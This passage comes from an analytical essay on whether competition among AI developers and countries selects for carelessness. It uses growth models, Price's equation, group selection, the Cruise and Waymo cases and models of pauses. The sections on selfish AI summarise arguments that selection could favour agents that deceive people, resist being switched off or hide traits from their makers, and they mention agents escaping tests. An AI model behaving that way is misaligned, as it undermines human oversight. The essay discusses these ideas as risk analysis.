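The factory owner faces two kinds of pressure that the debate about racing needs to keep separate. He may cut wages because he foresees bankruptcy, which is a choice like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, or he may pay well and go bankrupt, in which case the market has selected against him. Alexander also names limits on this process, including spare resources, customers' wishes and agreements between rivals. How far the process goes depends on the size of the advantage and what a company gives up to gain it, as a small calculation can show.

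### How much risk a fast company can afford

Suppose fast companies grow to 1.5 times their size each year and careful ones to 1.3 times, and each group starts with half the market. After five years the fast group is (1.5 ÷ 1.3)⁵ = 2.05 times as large as the careful group, so it holds about 67 per cent of the market. After ten years it holds 81 per cent.

Now suppose that each fast company also has a yearly chance, p, of an accident that ruins only that company. If there are many fast companies, the group grows to 1.5 × (1 − p) times its size each year. It grows more slowly than the careful group when this is less than 1.3, which happens when p is above 1 − 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 13.3 per cent.

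The result is different if an accident ruins every company, careful or not, because a yearly chance q of shared ruin multiplies both growth rates by 1 − q and leaves their ratio unchanged.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Who is ruined | Fast group's share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 67% |
| 5% | The fast company that has the accident | 61% |
| 13.3% | The fast company that has the accident | 50% |
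| 20% | The fast company that has the accident | 40% |
| 20% | Every company | 67%, if the market still exists |

In the last row, the market has a 33 per cent chance of still existing after five years. If it does, fast companies hold two thirds of it, the same share as if there had been no danger. Selection can't favour careful companies when a danger ruins everyone, because they end up no better off than the companies that caused it. Smaller accidents might still remove careless companies in time, if they come first and result from the same carelessness as the larger disaster.

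The calculation also shows that "the fastest survive" is misleading. If each fast company has a 5 per cent chance of ruin each year, about 40 per cent of them are gone after ten years, while every careful company remains. The fast group still holds 71 per cent of the market because its survivors have grown so much.

The growth rates in the example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the gap between them. The leading AI model typically stays in the lead for only about seven weeks, so speed may be a much smaller advantage than the example assumes. If careful companies grew to 1.45 times their size each year, the fast group would hold 54 per cent after five years, and a private risk above 3.3 per cent a year would make it lose ground.

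Companies can also change their ways, as Penrose pointed out. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 keeps this apart from selection:

change in the average = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is 1 for a fast company and 0 for a careful one, w is the company's growth, w̄ is the average growth, and Δz is any change in the company's own behaviour. The first term, the covariance of growth and speed, measures selection. The second, an average over companies, measures how much they change their behaviour. In the first year of the example, selection raises the fast group's share by 0.05 ÷ 1.4, or 3.6 percentage points. If a tenth of the careful group switches to fast methods that year, the fast group's share rises by another 4.6 points. A modest amount of imitation can therefore change an industry more than selection does.

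### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo, two companies that operated robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers), are an example. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise expanded faster, and by that autumn it was also carrying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston and testing in several other cities.

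On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

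Waymo survived and grew. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. This looks like the example with private ruin, in which the accident destroyed the fast company and left its market to the careful one.

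Factors other than speed may explain why Cruise closed and Waymo survived. When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so it might eventually have closed Cruise even without the accident. The regulator also objected to Cruise's lack of candour, which a slow company could have shown too. Waymo grew out of a project that Google began in 2009, before Cruise existed, and this early start may have allowed it to expand more slowly.

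Waymo no longer expands slowly, either. It still begins with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But within one week in October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox now compete with it.

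Waymo has had trouble expanding onto freeways. It began driving passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and paused in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In early November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, and another tried to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. California banned it from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway service in every state.

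Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. It was still working on a remedy for the one concerning closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the fault.

This doesn't mean Waymo has become as dangerous as the regulator judged Cruise to be. Waymo says the incidents in the construction zone caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew. Waymo's cars are still allowed to drive on California's ordinary streets.

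The two cases suggest that care can help a company survive when an accident is visible, investigators can trace it to one company, and a regulator can revoke that company's permission to operate. The freeway ban withdrew permission before anyone was hurt, and Waymo lost only part of its business. An AI developer whose model helps someone build a weapon may leave far less evidence, and a severe loss of control over AI might leave no careful rival to take over the market.

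### Few deaths among AI developers

Competition has had little time to weed out the leading AI companies. The four leaders are all still in business, including OpenAI after its break-in at Hugging Face. Some smaller developers have dropped out, such as Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi and stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Inflection dropped out because of money and talent, and nothing suggests that it failed because it was too careful.

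Faster-growing companies can come to dominate an industry even if none of their competitors fails, but with so few AI developers, chance has a large effect. One good model or one large customer can change the ranking. Finding out whether careful developers tend to lose market share would require many more companies or many more years.

The changes so far fit the second term of Price's equation, change within companies, better than the first, selection among them. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their safety policies, stayed in business and kept growing. Their changes don't show that the market removes companies that keep stricter policies.

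### Whether AI systems become selfish

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with selection among AI systems. His argument begins with companies that hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and more efficient than people. Managers check its work closely at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and eventually give it broad goals and access to bank accounts. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors.

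Customers also give their AI agents different restrictions. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only not to get caught, the second agent does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Other companies then copy the successful agent. Hendrycks expects that after many generations, which may be very short for software, the most common agents would be good at deceiving people, gathering resources and making themselves hard to switch off.

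Hendrycks calls AI agents selfish if they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers to improve efficiency and may see nothing wrong in it. Animals often help their relatives, or others that can return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither habit would protect people, because AI systems are not our relatives and very capable ones would gain little from our help.

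He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Neural networks performed better and replaced such programs, though even their makers don't fully understand how they work. This shows that developers accepted less transparency in return for performance. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody has ever had a transparent program that could do what today's models do, so developers weren't choosing between a safe and an unsafe version of the same product.

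The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring. Dog breeders, however, decide which dogs have puppies, and they have made many breeds obedient by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are like the dogs, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and sell. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself. In their view, Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding in order to show that it applies to AI, but then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody directs the selection.

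Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may be very different from what they would choose freely, so nearly all commercial AI development can count as natural selection. The disagreement is then about how freely developers can choose and how well they can see what their choices produce. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many bulldogs now have trouble breathing. AI developers that select for customers' approval could likewise unintentionally spread systems that flatter people or only appear useful. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could breed AI to kill.

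An AI system might also work out what its makers are selecting for and hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and responding. They don't rule out a disaster caused by deceptive AI, only that natural selection would be its cause.

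They also use the history of dangerous technologies to question whether competition makes products less safe. Flying has become much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am bore much of the cost of its own carelessness. Its security failures came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and it had to pay settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected companies to build cheap and dangerous reactors.

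But regulators set strict rules in both industries, so neither shows what competition does by itself. Hendrycks also cites aviation, to argue for regulating AI, and notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years. Boudry and Friederich agree that the result depends on regulation, liability and what customers want. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

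Boudry's later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), distinguishes selection from another reason AI systems might protect themselves. A system with almost any goal could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. He thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions, whereas selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures. The two arguments are independent, so showing that AI development resembles breeding would not settle the argument about goals.

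Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous in one case, if the systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral, which happens when people no longer control their breeding. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 did not bring this about, since people still decided which models to train and release. Companies could lose that control more gradually by letting AI systems design and choose their successors. Even then, Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would be blind, because a highly intelligent system would plan what it built, but its plans might still be bad for people.

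## Competition between groups and what it selects for

Selection could also act on groups of companies, such as all the AI developers in one country. A common objection to slowing down, "if we slow down, they win", is partly a claim about this kind of selection. It implies that countries that restrain their developers grow weaker while other countries grow stronger, until only unrestrained development is left. Hendrycks illustrates this with a story in which countries that resist handing decisions over to AI lose out and those that go along expand their influence. He calls the story hypothetical, so it is not evidence for the claim.

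Competition between groups can spread a trait that is a disadvantage within each group, so it doesn't always favour the ruthless. Charles Darwin proposed this process, called group selection, in 1871 to explain self-sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, he saw that a man who died for his tribe would often leave no children, but thought that a tribe with many such men would defeat most others. Whether group selection would spread restraint in AI depends on how restraint affects the success of the country that practises it.

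### Mice in haystacks

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers, and that this must have evolved by group selection because it helps the group and not the individual. The biologist John Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he and three colleagues had discussed the idea in Oxford and found it "interesting but false". Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, then examined how likely evolution by group selection was.

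Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes his best-known argument, a model in which mice live only in haystacks. One fertilized female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate with mice from other haystacks, and the cycle starts again. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones in the same haystack, but the population of a haystack with aggressive mice grows more slowly.

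Each haystack starts with four copies of the relevant gene, because the founding female brings her own pair and her mate's. In Maynard Smith's model, one aggressive copy among the four is enough for the aggressive version to take over the haystack before the mice leave. If 80 per cent of all copies are docile, only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of haystacks start without an aggressive copy. For the docile version to hold its share, each of those haystacks must send out nearly six times as many mice as each of the others.

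Prosocial World, which defends group selection, objects that this assumption makes docility as big a disadvantage as it could be. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on that assumption. In a group where everyone else holds back, a member who doesn't hold back still benefits from the others' restraint and leaves more offspring. Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within". Since individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups do, selfishness can spread before the group's advantage has much effect. By the end of the 1960s most biologists thought group selection was a weak force.

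### Careful labs in two groups

A small calculation shows when the group's advantage is large enough. Suppose two groups of AI labs, A and B, are the same size, and 80 per cent of the labs in A and 20 per cent of those in B are careful. Over one period, a lab's size is multiplied by 1 + b × (the share of careful labs in its group), and this multiplier is 0.2 lower if the lab itself is careful. The number b measures how much a group gains from its careful labs, perhaps because fewer thefts and accidents disrupt everyone's work. With b = 1, the result is as follows.

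| | Growth of careful labs | Growth of fast labs | Careful share before | Careful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | × 1.6 | × 1.8 | 80% | 78.0% |
| Group B | × 1.0 | × 1.2 | 20% | 17.2% |
| Both groups | | | 50% | 52.9% |

Careful labs' share falls within each group but rises overall, because most careful labs are in group A, which grows by 64% while group B grows by 16%.

Price's equation, which separated selection among companies from changes in their behaviour, can also separate selection between groups from selection within them. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, explains in *The Price Equation Program* (2018) that if we treat groups as the units, the covariance term measures the first and the other term measures the second.

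A's growth is 0.24 above the average of 1.4, and its careful share is 0.30 above average. B is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072. Dividing by 1.4 gives a gain of 5.1 percentage points. For the second term, each group's fall in careful share multiplied by its growth is 0.032, and dividing by 1.4 gives a loss of 2.3 points. The net gain is 2.9 points.

Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that there is no reason to expect in advance that either part will dominate. If b is only 0.2, the benefit to the group exactly offsets the loss to its careful labs. Both groups then stay the same size, the term for selection between groups is zero, and the careful share falls to 46.8 per cent.

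In this example, 36 per cent of the variation in carefulness among the labs lies between groups, so careful labs gain if 0.36 × b is more than the 0.2 they lose by being careful, which requires b to be above about 0.56. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. It comes from the theory of kin selection, which holds that altruism spreads when those who benefit are likely to carry the same gene, and there relatedness takes the place of the 0.36. Supporters of kin selection and group selection argued for decades, but Gardner concludes that the two theories describe the same process.

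Experiments with bacteria support the point that a benefit to the group is not enough for selection to favor a trait. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) studied swarming, which helps the whole bacterial population expand but puts the individuals that cooperate at a disadvantage. They varied the individual disadvantage and the group benefit in competition experiments and used the results in a model. Bacteria that always cooperated did well only when relatedness was high. Those that regulated their cooperation did well in a wider range of conditions, because they got the benefits of swarming without the large individual disadvantage.

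Price's equation can't show why a group grew, as *Beyond formal equivalence* warns. The table could look the same if careful labs contributed nothing to their group and A grew faster only because it had more chips. A cautious country's success is therefore weak evidence that caution caused it.

The gain in the example doesn't last. If the same rules apply every period, the careful share rises to 60 per cent after five periods, when nearly all the labs are in A. Selection between groups then has little effect, while fast labs keep gaining share inside A, and by the eleventh period the careful share is below half. Group competition can preserve restraint for long only if something keeps the groups different.

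### What group competition has favoured in people

People cooperate with strangers far more than most animals do, and some researchers think competition between groups is the reason. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) tested this in a computer simulation of early human foragers, with 20 groups of 26 people in each generation. A person could be altruistic or not, and parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders. Only parochial altruists would fight.

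The simulation began with no altruistic or parochial members, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. In every generation the groups met in pairs, and a meeting could turn hostile if either group had parochial members. War then broke out with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid damaging conflicts. The side with more fighters either won or fought to a draw, and the winners' children took the places of the dead.

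The two traits could spread only together. Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4 per cent of people were fighters and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were fighters and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation of the warlike state, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing.

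A simulation can show only that this could have happened. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They also say that conclusions about people today would have to take learning into account, since teaching can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

For AI, the result suggests that competition between countries would favour whatever kinds of cooperation within a country help it win. A country's labs might share warnings about break-ins and protect one another from theft, but they might just as well pool their chips to build a stronger system sooner. Hendrycks uses the same logic to argue that group selection wouldn't make AI systems kind to people. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and are vicious to other troops, and he expects AI systems to treat one another as troop members and people as outsiders.

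In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd use mathematical models and historical cases to argue that groups also compete through their cultures. In their models, newcomers tend to copy the majority and groups punish rule-breakers, so groups can stay different even when many people move between them. One of their cases is the Nuer of Sudan, who expanded at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka in the nineteenth century. Nuer customs let them gather larger war parties, and many defeated Dinka became Nuer.

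Selection between groups can be slow. In 1995, Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis used ethnographies of New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups died out, and got rates between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent a generation. At those rates, a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the extinction of groups that lacked it. Customs can spread much faster when groups copy successful neighbours, and only this copying could matter for AI policy in the coming years.

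In 1995, Frank published a mathematical model of how groups keep their members from competing destructively. Members draw on a common resource. Each gains by taking more than its neighbours, but the group produces less as the average take rises. Without policing, members end up taking a fraction 1 − r of the resource, where r is their relatedness, so unrelated members use up all of it. Frank then allowed members to use some of their own resources for policing. He found that policing could evolve even when relatedness was low, as long as it required few enough resources. Members who can no longer gain by taking more than their neighbours do best by making the group productive.

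A law that binds every lab in a country is a form of policing. Suppose all the labs in country A are careful because the law requires it, while none in country B are. A then grows to 1 + b − 0.2 times its size and B stays the same size, so careful labs gain share whenever b is above 0.2. Without the law, b had to be above 0.56. Careful labs can therefore gain share with a much smaller benefit from restraint if the law binds every lab than if each lab decides for itself.

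Some human organizations get a similar effect by choosing among groups instead of individuals. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that this ties each member's success to the group's, which gives members less reason to compete with one another. By contrast, when poultry breeders selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs, they produced a strain so aggressive that many birds died in attacks within six generations.

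### How well the analogy fits AI

The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading developers, so there are about two competing groups. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population of m groups, each of which can split in two when it reaches a maximum size, n. In this model, group selection favours cooperation if b/c > 1 + n/m, where b is the benefit of a cooperative act and c is its cost. If the maximum size is ten, the benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost when there are 100 groups, and more than twice the cost when there are ten.

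*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* models people who return favours and reports a milder result. Cooperation rises with the number of groups, M, and then levels off, in line with a factor of (M − 1)/M, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.95 for twenty. So two groups may be enough for some effect on cooperation on average. But the world will see only one contest between the United States and China, and a single discovery or political crisis could decide it, so a win by the less careful country wouldn't show that carelessness tends to win.

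Countries also don't have offspring. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* distinguishes two senses in which biologists use "group selection". In one, a group succeeds because its members do well on average. In the other, it succeeds because it produces new groups. The example with A and B requires only the first kind of success, and a country's AI industry can grow that way. But when groups split, the new ones can differ from one another by chance, which gives selection between groups new differences to act on. If two countries never split, the differences between them depend on their laws and politics.

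The example can also include mixing between the groups and benefits that cross borders. In the table, b is still 1, and the two middle columns are in percentage points.

| | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Careful share after one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +5.1 | −2.3 | 52.9% |
| A quarter of the labs in each group are first reassigned at random | +2.9 | −2.8 | 50.0% |
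| The benefit of careful labs reaches both groups equally | −1.3 | −2.3 | 46.4% |

Mixing wipes out the careful labs' gain because it makes the groups more alike. Pichugin (2015) explains that a selfish newcomer is more likely to take over a cooperative group than a cooperative newcomer is to take over a selfish one. But cooperative groups are more productive and so send out more migrants, which is why rare migration can sometimes help cooperation.

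Engineers who move to another country bring their habits with them but must obey its laws, so their movement threatens voluntary caution more than it threatens legal limits. The spread of ideas also reduces the pressure on countries not to slow down, because a country that slows its own labs still learns much of what faster labs abroad discover.

The case in the last row of the table is the most discouraging for advocates of restraint. If careful labs in A prevent a catastrophe that would also have struck B, B gets the same protection without contributing to it. Competition between the groups then works against care, as it does among companies that would all be ruined by the same disaster, because A bears the burden of being careful and benefits no more than B. Rivalry between countries might favour precautions against theft or faulty military software, because the country that takes them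 gets most of the benefit, but it would not favour precautions against losing control of AI.

### Military and economic pressure between states

The best argument for the analogy doesn't require many groups or any reproduction. A state can lose a war or come to depend on a rival's technology, and a single defeat can change its government or policies. AI may affect economic growth and military strength, for example through cyberattacks. A country whose developers gave it a large and lasting advantage in either could put heavy pressure on a country that had held its developers back.

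States usually respond to such pressure by copying their rivals. In 1853 American warships arrived in Japan to demand that it open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army and modern industry. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. A country that saw a less restrained rival pulling ahead would probably drop its own limits long before it was in danger of conquest. Both countries could then abandon restraint without either of them losing, much as careful companies can turn careless without going bankrupt. "If we slow down, they win" is most convincing as a prediction that governments will give up restraint under pressure.

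Even under military and economic pressure, how long a country can delay without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. If American developers all waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and Chinese developers kept their pace, the average American lead of seven months would shrink to four or five. When the lead was at its shortest, the same wait would have left one or two months. A delay of a year could put China ahead. Competitive pressure is therefore a much stronger argument against a long halt by one country than against a short delay.

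The example also treats every kind of restraint as a handicap. Guarding a model's weights against theft may slow a company's work, but it also keeps rivals from getting the model without developing it themselves. An army with unreliable AI may do worse than one that waited for better tests. In the example's terms, security and testing have a high b for the country that adopts them. Stopping a training run may have a low b, unless the country uses the time to make its systems more reliable.

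The less restrained state has not always won. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which went on to expand its own programme in secret. That programme gave the Soviet Union no lasting advantage, and the country collapsed in 1991 for other reasons. The United States lost almost nothing by giving up its biological weapons, because they added little to the strength of a state that already had nuclear ones. AI could add far more to a country's power, so a country that held back could lose much more.

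## Would more time make AI safer?

A company or country that slows down falls behind its rivals, so slowing down makes sense only if it brings some safety. The racing argument's fifth premise is that developers would use the extra time to lower the risk. But they may learn little in that time. Delay can even add to the danger, because people spend more months living with systems that are already dangerous.

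### Two kinds of hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It accumulates over time, since a system that runs longer has more chances to do something its developers did not intend. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan compares this to a climbing expedition, where every day spent high on the mountain is dangerous and so is every stretch of the climb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, as Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

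Without safety research, slower development would add state hazard and leave step hazard unchanged. Suppose that state hazard is 1 per cent a month and that reaching some higher level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.3. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If reaching that level takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48 and the probability is 38 per cent. If it takes 36 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66 and the probability is 48 per cent.

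Gan's formula for the hazard at any moment brings in safety research:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of advance] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, including methods for aligning, interpreting and testing models. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards. During a pause, capability stops increasing, so step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

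### When a month of delay lowers the risk

Suppose developers pause for a month, keep up their safety research, and then carry on exactly as they would have done without the pause. The month costs w, the state hazard of the system they already have. It also adds m to the stock of safety knowledge, which protects every later system. This multiplies the hazard still ahead, A, by e^(−m), which removes about m × A when m is small. The value of the month is therefore about

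m × A − w.

The pause lowers the risk if A is greater than w ÷ m. Otherwise it only lengthens people's exposure to the existing system.

In Gan's scenario m is 0.086, so a month of safety research removes about 8.2 per cent of the hazard ahead. Suppose the state hazard is 2 per cent a month, so that a one-month pause adds about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. If the hazard ahead is 1.0, the pause removes 0.082 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 63.2 to 60.8 per cent. If the hazard ahead is only 0.2, the pause removes 0.016, less than it adds, and the probability rises from 18.1 to 18.3 per cent. The pause breaks even when the hazard ahead is 0.02 ÷ 0.086, or about 0.23.

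Developers can lower the break-even point by doing more safety research during the pause. If the labs in Gan's scenario move their computing power from capability research to safety research, safety research gets eleven times its usual share, but the labs learn only about twice as fast. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because labs can study the models they have already deployed. Gan also assumes that the other half grows more slowly than the computing power put into it.

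| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Hazard ahead needed for a month to pay, if state hazard is 2% | When a pause stops paying in Gan's 18-month takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 × usual | 0.47 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% | Usual | 0.23 | Month 15.9 |
| Safety also gets the 50% from capability research | 2.16 × usual | 0.11 | Month 16.7 |

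In this scenario, a pause helps most early in the takeoff period. At the start, the existing system adds a hazard of only about 0.002 a month and a cumulative hazard of 1.39 lies ahead, so a month's pause at the usual rate of learning reduces the total hazard by 0.117. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. By then the current system is itself dangerous, and new knowledge can reduce only the little hazard that remains. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If systems stayed dangerous afterwards, more hazard would lie ahead and a late pause would help more.

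### What a year could buy

Gan derived the figure of 0.086 from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The project estimated the risk at full speed at 75 per cent and judged that it would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated how fast safety knowledge would have to grow to produce the drop. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

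The model is still useful for comparing different ways to use a one-year delay. In each delayed case below, the final system arrives 12 months late.

| Use of the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75% (assumed) |
| Slower capability research throughout, with 5% of computing power for safety | 47% |
| A pause at the start, with 5% for safety | 40% (assumed) |
| A pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety | 15% |

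How labs use the year matters about as much as whether they take it. Slowing down without extra safety work lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, while an early pause devoted to safety lowers it by 60.

A year's delay may not be enough if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. He considers limiting the hazard to about 5 per cent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the whole task takes at least 17 months. At half the assumed productivity, it would take at least 34 months. An 18-month takeoff period with a year's delay lasts only 30 months, so no schedule could meet the limit.

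Very productive safety research also makes a long delay less valuable, because less risk is left to remove. In Gan's racing paper, a 12-month pause cuts the risk by 35 percentage points at the assumed productivity. It cuts the risk by 26 points both at three quarters of that productivity (from 86 to 60 per cent) and at twice that productivity (from 32 to 6 per cent). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a similar pattern with a different model. The best waiting time is longest when safety improves at an intermediate to slow rate, because a short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves.

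### Chips that pile up during a pause

One objection to a pause is that companies would keep installing chips, so progress would jump when capability research resumed. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If labs pause capability research for the first 12 months and then put half of their computing power back into it, his equations imply that they reach the final system in about 11 more months, compared with 18 months without a pause. The system arrives in month 23, so a year's pause delays it by only about five months.

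The jump after a pause cancels more of the delay than of the safety gain. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent if labs move their research computing power to safety for a year and then return to full research. It is 15 per cent if they return to the original pace, though in that case the pause also starts six weeks earlier. A lab that has waited a year can keep to the original pace with only an eighth of its computing power on capability research, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety or customers. But every lab in a race would want to use more than an eighth, so a rule that ended with the pause would not prevent the jump.

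The objection may be stronger than these figures suggest. Gan's step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If staff miss more faults when capability rises quickly, each step would be more dangerous after a pause than before it. On the other hand, he assumes computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. Investors might buy fewer chips if they knew labs could not use them to train stronger models, so fewer would accumulate during a pause.

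### Rivals that keep going

A pause by careful developers could also let less careful ones catch up. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival is four to eight months behind the leading country and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up may take longer than the lead itself because followers would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

A pause is worth less if some developers ignore it. In the earlier example, a cumulative hazard of 1.0 lies ahead and a month's pause has a downside of 0.02. If the developers that pause are responsible for half of that hazard, their new knowledge removes 0.041 instead of 0.082. If they are responsible for only a quarter, the benefit barely offsets the downside. They could reduce the hazard further by publishing their safety methods, if their rivals used them.

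A pause could do more harm than good if it let a rival with less safety knowledge take the lead. Each new level of capability would then come with fewer protections, and future risk would increase. Gan therefore limits the delay at every stage of development, because a rival could overtake a lab partway through even if the lab later made up the lost time.

### Waiting for better models to study

Some of the most useful safety research may be impossible until stronger models exist. Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI, because researchers can study only weaker systems. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months once they have AGI, since they can probe its behaviour and use it to help with the research. He then expects fast progress to continue for perhaps another year, until the easier problems run out. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach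 AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

This result depends largely on the assumed burst of progress. Gan tests a milder version of the idea with a 12-month pause. Pausing at the start is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. Waiting until month nine becomes best only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as capability rises. Even then, waiting increases the reduction in risk only from 45 to 48 percentage points.

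A plan to hurry now and pause later also requires developers to stop when it is hardest, because they would be close to the largest reward in the race, perhaps with a rival a few months behind. Bostrom thinks leaders might take more care to make sound decisions at that point. The companies' record gives this only modest support, since the delays they have accepted on their own have lasted weeks. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

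Petri, the automated auditor, is some evidence that better models already speed up safety work, but they also speed up capability research. Developers can often test a capability gain the same day, but they may not learn whether a safety method works on stronger systems until they have built those systems. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the gap between them will widen unless developers slow down or move resources to safety.

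### Deaths and other costs of waiting

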